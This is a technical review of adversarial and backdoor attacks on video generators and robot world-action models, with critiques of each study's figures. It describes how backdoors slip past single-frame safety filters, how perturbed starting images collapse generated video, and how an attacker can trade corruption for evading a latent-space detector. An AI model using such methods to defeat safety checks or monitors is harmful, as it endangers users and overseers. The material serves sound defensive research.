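
A safety filter that inspects single frames is unlikely to detect harmful content spread over time. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, different numbers of frames from backdoored clips and warned it that harmful content might unfold gradually. It detected 2% of the clips from one frame, 12% from two, 20% from four, 25% from eight and 52% from sixteen, while the time per clip rose from 2.8 to 12.6 seconds. Without the warning, its best result was 12%. Two dedicated safety filters detected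 nothing, with or without the warning. The figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how useful even the 52% detection rate would be in practice.

Flagging anything that the prompt doesn't mention doesn't separate backdoored videos from clean ones. In a test with 50 clips of each kind, this approach flagged 22% of the clean clips and 18% of the backdoored ones, because every video contains details that nobody asked for. When Wang and colleagues specified what to look for, a video-reading model found the hidden content in 80% to 96% of triggered clips. Detection therefore seems difficult more because the target is unknown than because models can't detect it.

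Safety filters can also fail without a backdoor. *Two Frames Matter* (2026) found that a generator can produce content the filters should have blocked when it fills in what happens between frames.

Later backdoors apply the idea to models that predict the consequences of actions. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a short sequence of camera movements as the trigger, after which an interactive video freezes and stops responding to the user. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) trains a driving model to leave an oncoming delivery rider out of its predicted future. With 5% of its training clips poisoned, the model did this in 92.5% of triggered cases and showed a clear road instead. It learned to predict this from real recordings of roads without a rider, so the predicted frames contained nothing visually unusual for a quality check to detect.

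## How small errors grow in video generated block by block

BadAction and BadDreamer need access to a model's training. An autoregressive video model can also go wrong without any tampering, because each finished block becomes part of the history for the next. If a face comes out slightly blurred in one block, the model continues from the blurred face and may blur it more in the next block. An attacker can try to exploit this by planting a small error at the start and letting the model enlarge it.

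The underlying problem is usually called exposure bias. Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, describe it as a mismatch between training, where a model continues real footage, and use, where it continues its own flawed output. Over time, colours become too strong, surfaces lose texture and motion becomes less varied.

A technique called history guidance steers each new block towards agreement with earlier frames. According to Po and colleagues, it works well over short stretches but can make long videos worse, because the model also stays consistent with frames that have already drifted.

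### Inherited error and new error

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation*, separate the errors a model inherits from those it adds. Let d_k be the difference, after block k, between the state the model has reached and a reference state. The state includes the history and anything else the model needs in order to continue. Then

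d_{k+1} = A_k · d_k + e_{k+1}

The new error, e_{k+1}, is the mistake the model would make even if its state were correct up to that point. The inherited error is A_k · d_k, where A_k describes how generating one more block enlarges, shrinks or redirects the existing difference. Applying the equation repeatedly from block j to a later block K gives

d_K = (A_{K−1} ⋯ A_j) · d_j + Σ (A_{K−1} ⋯ A_m) · e_m, summed from m = j + 1 to K

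The first term is what remains of a difference already present at block j, such as one planted by an attacker. The sum is what remains of the model's own later mistakes. Both kinds of error pass through the same later blocks, so making a model less sensitive to its own mistakes may also make it less sensitive to an attack.

For a simplified case, replace every A_k with the same number:

| Factor per block | A single error of 1, after 60 more blocks | A new error of 1 in each of 60 blocks, total at the end |
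| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 60 |
| 1.05 | 18.7 | 354 |

Over 60 blocks, an early error can nearly disappear or become 19 times as large, depending on a small difference in the factor by which each block multiplies it. Sixty blocks are only about 45 seconds of video in a typical Wan-based model that generates three latents per block. Even with a factor of 0.95, if every block adds a new error of the same size, the total settles at about 20 times that size, so a video can get worse although each error fades.

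Theoretical results differ partly because papers add up errors differently. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) concludes that small errors accumulate linearly on average and quadratically in the worst case. The middle row of the table shows how quadratic growth can arise. The error in the last block is 60, but the errors in all the blocks add up to 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830, about half of 60². *TriTD* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total that gives early errors more weight because they have longer to spread, which makes the starting image an attractive target for an attack.

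In a real model, A_k is a large matrix rather than a single number, so it can enlarge errors in some directions while shrinking them in others. Random noise spreads over all directions, but an attacker can look for those in which the model enlarges errors.

### How much errors grow in practice

*ZenAttention* (2026), a study about making generators faster, provides one of the clearest measurements of how small errors grow. Song, Zhu and colleagues ran Self-Forcing, an autoregressive version of Wan, with attention calculated at 4-bit precision, which introduces a small error in every calculation. They generated each video twice, once with the model's own history and once with the history from an exact run, which removes the inherited error.

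With one 4-bit method, the later blocks lost 8.5% of their fine detail when the history was correct and 25.3% when the model generated the history itself. With another, the losses were 3.4% and 10.3%. Feeding errors back through the history roughly tripled the loss in both cases. The loss stopped growing once the oldest blocks began to drop out of the model's limited history, so it did not show the runaway growth in the table's last row. The test covered eight scenes of about 11 seconds each.

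Song and colleagues also tested whether the direction of an error matters. The second 4-bit method tends to blur the picture. When they replaced its errors with random ones of the same size, the loss with the model's own history fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. When they reversed the errors, fine detail grew by 17.9% and the picture became too sharp. Errors in a consistent direction accumulate much more than random ones, which partly cancel. This is a reason to expect an adversarial perturbation to do more harm than noise of the same size.

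Ordinary drift also has a fairly constant direction. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same noisy latents twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one, and compared the predicted velocities. About 95% of the difference stayed the same when they changed the random noise. The model's errors are therefore largely predictable, and a small added network can learn to correct them.

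Drift has causes other than exposure bias. *Trajectory Forcing* cites earlier work in which colour shifts and blur remained after training had removed the mismatch between real and generated histories. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a memory bottleneck, the loss of information about earlier frames, is unavoidable in the models it analyses. A model may therefore redraw a room incorrectly when the camera returns to it, even if every frame in between was sharp.

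### An attack through the starting image

The user of an interactive world model typically supplies a picture and then moves through the scene with camera movements or key presses. Shen and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter only the picture. They point out that this attacker has no correct future video to compare the result with and doesn't know which controls the user will choose. Backpropagating through a whole generated video would also require too much computation.

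BadWorld, their attack, avoids the first obstacle by targeting the velocity that the model predicts for a denoising step. They define four objectives. In the table, v is the predicted velocity and v_still is the velocity that would lead to a still video of the original picture:

| Objective | Loss to minimise | Intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity-Min | ‖v‖² | Steps are too small, so noise remains |
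| Velocity-Max | −‖v‖² | Steps are too large, so contrast and colours become extreme |
| Drift-Min | ‖v − v_still‖² | The scene stops changing |
| Drift-Max | −‖v − v_still‖² | The scene departs from the original picture |

In the earlier denoising example, the correct velocity of −3 takes a noise value of −1 back to a latent value of 2. If Velocity-Min halves the velocity to −1.5, the result is only 0.5, so part of the noise remains. When Shen and colleagues scaled the velocities by hand, steps that were too small produced grey, blurry and disordered frames, while steps too large by a similar amount did less damage to the video's coherence.

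Predicting a velocity normally requires the partly denoised future block, which the attacker doesn't have. But this block is almost pure noise at the start of denoising, so BadWorld uses only the steps where noise makes up at least 95% of the mixture and replaces the block with random noise. It uses repeated copies of the altered picture as the history. A more realistic history, taken from videos the model generated from the altered picture, hardly improved the attack.

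To address the second obstacle, the basic attack draws a new random camera path at every PGD step. An extended version searches for paths that resist the attack. It uses three numbers to describe how far the camera turns, moves forwards and moves sideways in each frame. An evolutionary search tries many paths, keeps those on which the current perturbation works worst, and tries similar ones. PGD then improves the perturbation on the most resistant paths, and the two stages alternate.

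### What the attack achieved

Shen and colleagues tested two open world models. Astra, which is built on Wan, follows continuous camera movements, while the smaller Matrix-Game 2.0 follows discrete commands. They used 100 landscape pictures for Astra and 100 frames from the game *Grand Theft Auto* for Matrix-Game, and generated three videos from each image, each with different controls. The perturbation budget was 0.05, which is about 13 of 255 levels if colour values run from 0 to 1 and about 6 if they run from −1 to 1. They compared the attack with random noise that had the same average and variance as the attack's perturbations.

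The discussion in *BadWorld* repeats Astra's figures for Matrix-Game, so the values here come from its results tables. Imaging quality measures faults such as noise and blur in single frames. For MEt3R, the measure of 3D inconsistency, higher is worse:

| Treatment | Astra: background consistency | Imaging quality | MEt3R | Matrix-Game: background consistency | Imaging quality | MEt3R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
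| None | 0.915 | 0.690 | 0.151 | 0.973 | 0.648 | 0.098 |
| Random noise | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.150 | 0.974 | 0.647 | 0.101 |
| Velocity-Min | 0.845 | 0.513 | 0.264 | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.204 |
| Velocity-Max | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.154 | 0.964 | 0.491 | 0.119 |
| Drift-Min | 0.908 | 0.601 | 0.166 | 0.964 | 0.623 | 0.101 |
| Drift-Max | 0.866 | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.965 | 0.364 | 0.159 |

Random noise had almost no effect on either model, so the damage depends on the perturbation's pattern as well as its size. Velocity-Min increased the MEt3R error by 75% on Astra and roughly doubled it on Matrix-Game. On Matrix-Game, Drift-Max lowered imaging quality further than Velocity-Min did. Background consistency hardly fell there, although Shen and colleagues describe a complete collapse of the picture. They scored these longer videos in short segments, and a background that has already collapsed can still look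 similar from one frame to the next.

Drift-Min produced nearly still videos on Matrix-Game, and its MEt3R error is close to that of clean videos, as expected. But the similarity between first and last frames fell from 0.796 to 0.631, although stillness should have raised it. Velocity-Max also scores 0.631, so one of the two values may be a copying error.

Searching for resistant camera paths added very little to the attack. Across all the Astra pictures, the average MEt3R error rose from 0.264 to 0.265, while average imaging quality rose from 0.513 to 0.524, so the attack damaged imaging quality slightly less. On the ten pictures that had best resisted the basic attack, with seven paths each, the error rose from 0.249 to 0.256 and imaging quality stayed at 0.556. Random paths seem to be enough for most pictures, so not knowing the user's controls is a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

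Concentrating the attack on the early denoising steps mattered far more. When Shen and colleagues used all the steps equally, the MEt3R error was only 0.167 and imaging quality was higher than without an attack. They conclude that the early steps are the vulnerable ones because they determine the overall structure. However, the test may exaggerate the difference, since pure noise is a poor substitute for a half-denoised block.

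In a test with ten pictures, JPEG compression at quality 75 removed most of the attack's effect. It reduced the MEt3R error from 0.266 to 0.164, not far above the 0.151 for clean pictures, and raised imaging quality from 0.506 to 0.670. A smoothing filter reduced the MEt3R error to 0.191. Shen and colleagues therefore overstate the attack's robustness when they conclude that standard filters do not easily neutralise the perturbations.

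Patterns computed on Matrix-Game lowered Astra's imaging quality from 0.553 to 0.515, but patterns computed on Astra lowered Matrix-Game's only from 0.659 to 0.645. The two models use pictures of different sizes, and resizing probably damaged the patterns.

Shen and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that build up from block to block, but they don't break down their scores by block. The altered picture remains an input for every block, and the attack optimises its effect on early and late blocks alike, so it may damage each one directly. Astra's videos contained only about four blocks of eight latents each, and an error growing by 5% per block would increase by only 22% over four blocks. BadWorld is good evidence that a small change to the starting image can ruin an interactive video, whereas ordinary noise fades from later frames in image-to-video models. But the paper doesn't show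 that the error grew from block to block.

### Training on the most harmful histories

Xia and colleagues use perturbations to make a model more robust. They start from a weakness that remains in Self-Forcing, which already trains on its own output. In one example, they altered a single block of the history and left the random noise for all later blocks unchanged. Ring-shaped patterns appeared in the background earlier than in the unaltered video and grew steadily stronger.

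In Adversarial Gradient Forcing, the model generates a five-second video of seven blocks. The method picks one block and computes how changing its latents would affect the training loss of all later blocks. This loss measures how much the model's videos differ statistically from those of a much larger teacher model. The method then alters the chosen block in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and trains the model to continue well from both the original history and the altered one.

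The perturbation, δ, has a fixed average size:

δ = ε · u / RMS(u)

Here u is the gradient averaged over the block's latent frames, RMS is the root mean square of its values, and ε is 0.05. This ε limits the average change in the latents, whereas the pixel budgets of most attacks limit the largest change.

Xia and colleagues use the loss because a large change in the video isn't necessarily harmful. If a slightly different history makes a wave break a moment later, every pixel of the wave may change while the video remains just as good. Song and colleagues likewise found that an error of only 0.17% in the attention outputs made a video develop differently within one or two blocks.

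During the first half of training, another term keeps the two versions similar at the first denoising step, which largely determines the scene's layout. The model can then differ in the details.

The main test used 120 prompts and videos of four minutes. Xia and colleagues compared their model with five others based on the same small version of Wan: Self-Forcing, Causal Forcing, LongLive, SGF and OPSD-V. The quality score is the average of subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality:

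| Model | Quality over four minutes | Change from first to last 20 seconds | Dynamic degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Forcing | 82.47 | −2.61 | 63.2 |
| Causal Forcing | 81.79 | −1.46 | 91.4 |
| LongLive | 83.62 | −1.13 | 49.5 |
| SGF | 84.07 | −0.96 | 51.1 |
| OPSD-V | 82.84 | −1.43 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial Gradient Forcing | 84.82 | +0.03 | 62.5 |

The new model's quality stayed nearly constant for four minutes. Its videos had about as much motion as Self-Forcing's, so its score did not come from frozen video. Twelve people ranked the six models' videos without knowing which model made each one. The new model had the best average rank, 2.23, ahead of LongLive at 2.85.

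Most of the improvement is in the appearance of single frames. Compared with Self-Forcing, aesthetic quality rose by 6.2 points and imaging quality by 3.7, while the three temporal measures rose by less than 1 point each. The score over time also does not compare late frames with the opening scene, so it can miss a gradual change of subject.

When Xia and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise of the same average size instead of the chosen perturbations, the quality score for four-minute videos fell from 84.82 to 75.11, far below Self-Forcing. Even on five-second videos, the noise-trained model's overall score was only 71.09, compared with 82.03. The noise seems to have damaged the model generally, so the gap of 9.71 points overstates the benefit of choosing the direction well. Without the term that keeps the two versions similar, the method scored 82.75, only slightly above Self-Forcing,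 so the harmful histories need this term to be of much use. Each variant was trained only once.

### Whether this training would stop an attack

Adversarial Gradient Forcing has not been tested against an attack like BadWorld. The model generates video from text alone, so it has no starting image to alter, and its training perturbs the latents of the history.

In the closest test, Xia and colleagues interfered with the history while the models were running. Between seconds 30 and 60 of each video, they altered every new block before the model stored it, using a gradual blur in one version and an adversarial pattern in the other. They computed the pattern separately for each model and prompt, and its average size was 0.30, six times the size used in training. After second 60, they let the models continue undisturbed.

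All six models lost quality during the interference and recovered afterwards. From second 90 onwards, after the adversarial pattern, the new model averaged 0.13 points below its starting level, and the others averaged 1.0 to 2.3 points below theirs. However, the tables for undisturbed videos show that the other models lose about as much over nearly the same period. The interference therefore did little lasting damage to any model's quality score, and the later decline seems to come mainly from new errors. The planted error behaved as if its factor in the recursion were below 1.

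These results may not carry over to an altered starting image. All six models permanently keep three latents from the opening of the video and otherwise use only the nine most recent ones. The altered blocks soon dropped out of this history, while the clean opening remained. If the starting image were perturbed, the three permanent latents would be affected for the whole video. A fair test would apply this kind of training to a world model such as Astra and then compute a new BadWorld perturbation against the trained version, because an attacker can adapt to the defence.

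### Other defences against drift

*Recast the Past* (2026) groups existing defences into using the history more robustly, training on histories that contain errors, and planning, which generates some distant frames first to guide the blocks in between.

Po and colleagues easily make training examples for error recovery by letting a model continue a real frame until the video deteriorates, then reversing the video. The reversed clip starts with faulty frames and ends with the real one, so it shows how to get from a drifted state back to a good one. They change the prompt to say that the video runs backwards, so that it still describes the clip accurately. *Geometry as Address* (2026) trains a camera-controlled model on milder faults. It adds a little noise to the real earlier frames and removes it with a single denoising step, which leaves small distortions like those in generated video.

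Wang and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on to predict the velocity that a clean history would have produced. They measured drift as the image quality of the first fifth of a video minus that of the whole video. For 50-second videos from 128 prompts, the add-on reduced this difference from 11.3 to 1.65 when trained without real footage, and to −0.16 when trained with 40 real clips. BAgger's published figure is 3.57, but with a different base model and prompts. The add-on's success against drift is little evidence of resistance to attack, because it learns the errors that the model usually makes and an attacker can search for unusual ones.

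A model can also repair its history while it runs. *Learning-to-Memorize* (2026) trains a system to decide which past frames to keep. *TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. After each block, it compares the average latents at every position in the picture with those of the previous block and selects the 10% of positions that changed most. If their change is more than two standard deviations above the average for earlier blocks, TokenTrim removes those positions from the stored history and generates the block once more. For example, if that average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a change above 1.2 triggers the repair.

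On 30-second videos, TokenTrim raised Self-Forcing's overall VBench score from 75.93 to 81.84 and that of a similar model, Rolling Forcing, from 75.12 to 79.67. Rolling Forcing took only 8% more time with TokenTrim than without it. About half of its gain depended on a separate method that stabilises motion in the first block, and without that method the score was 77.33. The score fell to 68.25 when TokenTrim removed 20% of the positions in the history instead of 10%.

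TokenTrim is designed to catch sudden changes. An error that grows by a similar small amount in every block would also raise the average and might never trigger a repair. A perturbation in the starting image would be even harder to catch, because TokenTrim makes no repairs during the first two blocks and would have no clean block for comparison.

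## When an agent plans from a corrupted imagined future

A corrupted video does physical harm only when something acts on it, and robots have begun to act on generated video. A world-action model predicts both how a scene will change and how the robot should move, and developers often build it from a video generator such as Wan. The frames or latents it predicts are the robot's imagined future. BadWorld only ruined the video, while the driving attack by Guo and colleagues altered route plans that no car followed. In the studies below, a robot carries out the actions, mostly in simulation, and the researchers mainly measure the share of trials in which it completes its task.

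### Four ways to use an imagined future

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that use world models as policies, as simulators for training and as planners. A policy turns camera images into movements. The policy LingBot-VA, for example, predicts the next frames and then works out which movements lead to them, so the imagined future is one of its internal features. Other agents train in imagined futures. A planner imagines the results of several candidate actions, carries out the one with the best score, and repeats the process a few steps later. A world model can also support a safety check, which imagines the result of the policy's chosen action and blocks the action if the result looks dangerous.

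| Use of the imagined future | When reality can correct an error |
| --- | --- |
| Internal feature of a policy | When the next camera image arrives |
| Training a policy | When the trained policy meets the real world |
| Scoring candidate actions | After the chosen action, and never for the rejected ones |
| Checking an action for safety | After the action, and possibly after an accident |

A simple example shows how new camera images help. Suppose a gripper hovers over a cup, and at every step it moves 80% of the way to where the imagined future places the cup. If e_k is the gripper's distance from the cup after step k and b_k is the error in the imagined position, then

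e_{k+1} = 0.2·e_k + 0.8·b_k

A single prediction that is off by 2 cm moves the gripper 1.6 cm away from the cup. If the following predictions are correct, the distance shrinks to 0.32 cm and then to 0.06 cm. Errors in block-by-block video follow a recursion of the same form, but the history there consists of the model's own output, whereas the agent gets a new image of the real cup at every step.

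The correction works only if the new images are clean. If an attacker alters every image so that the prediction is always 2 cm off, the distance grows to 1.6, then 1.92, then 1.98 cm, and stays close to 2 cm. Even a clean image comes too late if the gripper has already knocked the cup over.

A planner also receives new images, but they show only the result of the action it chose, not whether a rejected action would have worked better. A safety check happens before there is any result to observe.

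### Corrupting a future and steering it

Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, argue that a robust policy doesn't guarantee a robust planner or safety check, because these rely on the imagined future itself. Their attacker has white-box access to the world-action model but can change only the camera image, and uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a perturbation that changes the imagined future. The perturbation budgets go up to 1.5, on a scale the paper doesn't state. The scale is probably wider than 0 to 1, because on that scale a budget of 1.5 would let any pixel take any value.

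The experiments tested three models on simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot arms. RynnVLA-002 can generate future images, but its action component doesn't use them, whereas LingBot-VA's does. LaDi-WM predicts features of future images and uses them to refine its actions, which gives it the strongest link of the three between prediction and action.

The image and action components of RynnVLA-002 share an underlying network. Attacking the model's imagined images disturbed its actions, though less than attacking the actions directly. The effect did not carry over to another version of the model, which still succeeded 100% of the time under patterns computed on the first version's imagined images. A direct attack on the second version's actions reduced its success to 0%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the direct attack had access to the version being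 tested.

On LingBot-VA, Chen and colleagues distinguish between corrupting the imagined future and steering it. Corruption means any large departure from the future that the model would have imagined from the clean image:

corruption = 1 − cos(z_adv, z_clean)

Here z_adv and z_clean are the imagined latents with and without the attack. The averages for five tasks were:

| Budget | Corruption by the attack | Corruption by random noise | Approximate ratio |
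| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.006 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.013 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.109 | 4 |

The ratio of 60 comes from the smallest budget, where random noise has almost no effect. At a budget of 0.2, the corruption is visible in the decoded frames as smeared objects, ghost images and a torn region.

It's less clear how much this corruption would mislead a system that uses the imagined future. One verifier rejected every corrupted future at budgets of 0.1 and above, but it measured similarity to the clean future, which is what the attack minimises. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried an independent classifier that recognises the robot's task from the imagined future. It named the wrong task in only 12% of attacked cases, compared with 0% for random noise. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on the visual features that such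 models use to choose actions, also found that a stronger internal disturbance doesn't necessarily cause a greater loss of control.

At a budget of 0.1, the attack changed the latents for the imagined frames about 24 times as much as the latent for the current frame, but at 0.8 it changed them only about twice as much. The larger change in the imagined frames fits the account in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), where an early encoding error spreads and grows in the later stages of prediction.

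Steering means making the model imagine a particular future that the attacker has chosen. Chen and colleagues measure it by how much of the distance to the target the attack removes:

gap closed = 1 − ‖z_adv − z_target‖ / ‖z_clean − z_target‖

The attack's effect is measured by how much of the gap between the clean future and the target it closes, so moving the imagined future from 10 units away to 8 closes 0.2 of the gap. When the target was the future for the same camera image with a different instruction, the attack closed about half the gap and fooled a verifier in all 5 attempts, but the two futures were already 89% similar before the attack. When the target was a different scene, the attack closed 0.207 of the gap on average and fooled the verifier in none of 8 cases. The decoded frames still showed the original scene.

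Corruption is probably so much easier than producing one specific target scene because many different errors would do. Eight cases are too few to rule out occasional success at producing the target, though. If the true success rate were 30%, all eight attempts would still fail about 6% of the time.

### A reactive policy and a planner

Chen and colleagues had LingBot-VA carry out ten long tasks, taking new camera images as it worked. Over 143 to 190 trials per condition, the success rate was 0.978 with clean images and 0.966 when the imagined future was attacked with a budget of 0.8. They attribute this robustness to correction by real observations.

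Two of their other results weaken this explanation. A direct attack on the camera image, with a budget of 1.5, lowered success only to 0.943, so their attacks may have been poor at finding this policy's weaknesses. Random noise with budgets of 0.8 to 1.2 reduced success to 0, even though noise corrupts the imagined future much less than the attack does. New images evidently didn't correct the effect of that noise.

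For the planner, they built a controller on top of LaDi-WM. Every five steps, it samples four candidate actions, imagines and scores the result of each, and picks the best. They tested it on one task, with 20 trials per condition. With clean images, the planner succeeded in 0.55 of the trials:

| Budget | Success under random noise | Success under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
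| 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

At a budget of 0.01, the planner succeeded in 14 trials under random noise and in one under attack. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), so the perturbation's pattern mattered, not just its size. The success rate under noise was higher than the clean rate, but with 20 trials that difference could easily be due to chance.

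Chen and colleagues present the two experiments as a contrast between a robust policy and a fragile planner. However, the experiments used different models, different numbers of tasks and budgets that differed by a factor of 80. A fair comparison would test one model with and without planning under the same attack.

### Did the imagined future cause the failure?

The planner uses the camera image once to score its candidates and again when it carries out the chosen action. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the attacked image to only one of these steps at a time, using a budget of 0.06 and 20 trials per condition:

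| Image for scoring | Image for execution | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Clean | 0.55 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.60 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.00 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.00 |

Corrupting the futures that the planner compares did no measurable harm. All four candidates come from the same trained policy, so perhaps any of them was good enough. An attack designed to make the planner choose a bad action might do more damage.

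The failure came from the execution step, where LaDi-WM uses the attacked image both directly and to generate an imagined future that refines the action. Both routes pass through the same image encoder, so altering the image cannot isolate the effect of either one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their test therefore doesn't show that a corrupted imagined future caused the failure. It also used six times the perturbation budget of the headline result, a level at which random noise may already have been harmful. Settling the question would require keeping the image clean and altering only the imagined latents.

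In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on other attacks by swapping features inside the model. They computed one pattern per model, limited to a change of 4 out of 255 levels, and added it to every image from every camera in every task. Each pattern pushes one component of the robot's movement towards an extreme value. The patterns reduced success to between 0% and 11% on eight world-action models. LingBot-VA, which had seemed robust, succeeded in only 4% of trials on LIBERO's long tasks. New observations could not correct the error because every new image carried the same pattern, as with the gripper that stays 2 cm off.

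To trace the route of the attack, Dai and colleagues ran each model on a clean and an attacked image with the same random noise. They then repeated the attacked run, but let the action component read the clean run's imagined future. If T is how far the attack moves the action towards its target and T′ is how far it still moves after the swap, then the swap removes the share

R = 1 − T′/T

In the five models whose action component reads the imagined future, the swap removed 61% to 94% of the attack's effect on the robot's actions, and in LingBot-VA it removed 83%. An attack can therefore change the robot's movements mostly through the imagined future. Dai and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the robot would have completed after the swap.

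The attack can succeed without corrupting an imagined future. It also reduced success to 0% for FastWAM, which learns to predict future frames during training but doesn't use an imagined future when it acts.

These results also qualify the finding that steering is difficult. Changing an entire imagined scene into another one is hard, but an attacker who wants to move a robot's arm only has to shift one component of its action.

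### A normal future and a wrong action

A safety check that looks only at the imagined future depends on the assumption that the robot will do what that future shows. Dai and colleagues tested this assumption with a second version of their attack, which also keeps the imagined future close to the clean one. In three of the five models, this version worked mainly through the features of the current image rather than through the imagined future. Restoring those features removed 87% to 99% of the effect, while restoring the clean imagined future removed only 9% to 15%.

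A comparison of imagined and real outcomes for one of these models, FastWAM-Joint, covered 200 starting positions. In 93% of cases, the imagined future looked more like what the robot would have done without the attack than like what it actually did. The gripper ended up an average of 13.3 cm from its normal position. A monitor that inspects only the imagined future would register a nearly normal movement while the gripper goes somewhere else.

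Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, had looked for the same mismatch without white-box access. Their attack tests perturbations on the running model and computes a new one each time the robot plans. With a perturbation budget of about 8 of 255 levels, it reduced the LIBERO success rate of a FastWAM-style policy that outputs only actions from 96.5% to 43.1%. The success rates of two versions that also imagine a future fell from about 98% to between 61% and 67%.

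Random noise within the same limit accounts for much of the damage to the two versions that imagine a future. It left them with 71.0% and 75.2% success, and searching for a harmful pattern lowered success by only about 10 more points. The claim that the imagined future stays normal is also weaker here, because the term meant to keep it normal reduced its departure from the clean future by only 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04. The attack needs no internal access, but it takes many seconds per plan, which would be too slow against most moving robots.

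### When clean images return

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether new observations can correct a corrupted imagined future, because it includes tests in which the attack was removed partway through a task. The attack replaces a fixed square covering about 6.5% of the camera input with a conspicuous pattern. The attacker can compute this pattern using only the public image encoder and six pictures from one task. The attack reduced FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO from 97.65% to 0%, while a random pattern in the same place reduced it to 81.45%. When a real robot arm had to put a banana in a bowl, the attack reduced success from 92% to 0%, with 50 trials per condition.

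When Lu and colleagues removed the pattern, the robot's gripper commands started to recover at the next plan. Some tasks still succeeded after 20 plans under attack. But if the robot had already dropped or misplaced an object, a clean image could not undo that. Clean observations therefore correct the policy, provided that the robot can still complete the task from where it is.

The pattern worked only in the position Lu and colleagues had computed it for. When they moved it to another corner of the image without recomputing it, the agent still succeeded 93.5% to 95% of the time. When they computed a new pattern for each corner, the agent's success rate again fell to 0%. Moving the camera slightly might therefore stop a particular pattern, but it would not remove the weakness.

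### Moved cameras, odd backgrounds and noise

Zhang and colleagues tested such models under changes not designed to cause failure. On a set of two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 92.1% to 74.2% on average. It stayed fairly high under image noise (80.9%) and new lighting (89.0%), but dropped sharply when the camera moved (28.9%) or the arms started in a different position (36.2%). On single-armed tasks, the success rate of the world-action model Cosmos-Policy fell from 98.5% to 82.2%. Camera changes (75.8%) and new starting positions (63.3%) again lowered success the most.

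Zhang and colleagues also looked at the futures that Cosmos-Policy imagined. These remained accurate under noise and lighting changes, and the model removed noise from the moving arm. With some unusual backgrounds, the imagined frames had severe distortions and the wrong colours, which the researchers expect to cause inaccurate actions. The success rate with changed backgrounds was still 88.9%, so either the worst distortions were rare or the policy often worked despite them.

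Results from other tests were equally uneven. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applied 22 fixed changes to one set of LIBERO tasks, and Cosmos Policy's success ranged from 13.3% to 100% depending on the change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two world-action models differed substantially in which disturbances they could handle. Good results with ordinary noise are also little evidence that a model can resist an attacker. LingBot-VA succeeded in 80.9% of Zhang and colleagues' noisy trials, but Dai and colleagues' faint pattern made it fail almost every time on LIBERO.

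### Detecting a corrupted future

Chen and colleagues propose a detector that feeds the imagined latents back to the world model's own denoiser at low noise levels and scores them by the average size of the predicted velocity. A corrupted future differs from the natural futures the model learned in training, so the denoiser predicts a larger correction. In one test, the score was 0.369 for clean futures and 0.562 for corrupted ones. The detector needs no training and no clean copy for comparison, but its operator must choose the score that triggers an alarm.

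Chen and colleagues report the detector's accuracy as AUC, the chance that it scores a random corrupted future higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On eight LingBot-VA tasks, AUC was 0.89 at an attack budget of 0.1 and 1.00 at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 62% of attacks at a budget of 0.1 and all of them at 0.2 and 0.4. Simpler statistics, such as the overall size of the latents, did no better than guessing. They report no detector results for LaDi-WM, where an attack with a budget of 0.01 was enough to defeat the planner.

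An attacker who knows about the detector can try to keep its score low. Chen and colleagues simulated this by minimising

L = −corruption + λ · detector score

where a larger λ makes evasion more important. They tested four tasks:

| λ | AUC | Corruption | Share of full corruption kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.279 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.241 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.156 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 23% |

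The table shows a gradual trade-off between evasion and corruption, although they conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up corruption. With λ at 2, the detector usually rates the attacked futures as more natural than the clean ones, yet the attack keeps 56% of its full corruption, or 0.156. That is higher than the 0.135 that Chen and colleagues described as about 60 times the effect of random noise.

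A defender could also raise an alarm when the score is suspiciously low, which would catch many of the attacks with λ at 8. The attacker could respond by aiming for a normal score, with λ somewhere between 0.5 and 2, where corruption lies between 0.156 and 0.241. The test did not include a planner or a safety check, so it is unknown whether that much corruption would make either fail.

If a robot stops whenever a detector flags its imagined future as suspicious, an attacker can also keep it from working by triggering alarms. Chen and colleagues first tested such a safety gate on only three cases, and the results suggested a catastrophic loss of successful tasks and an AUC of 1.00. With 179 cases, the AUC was 0.771 and the attack lowered the success rate by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on how many false alarms the gate allowed.

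### Comparing the future with reality

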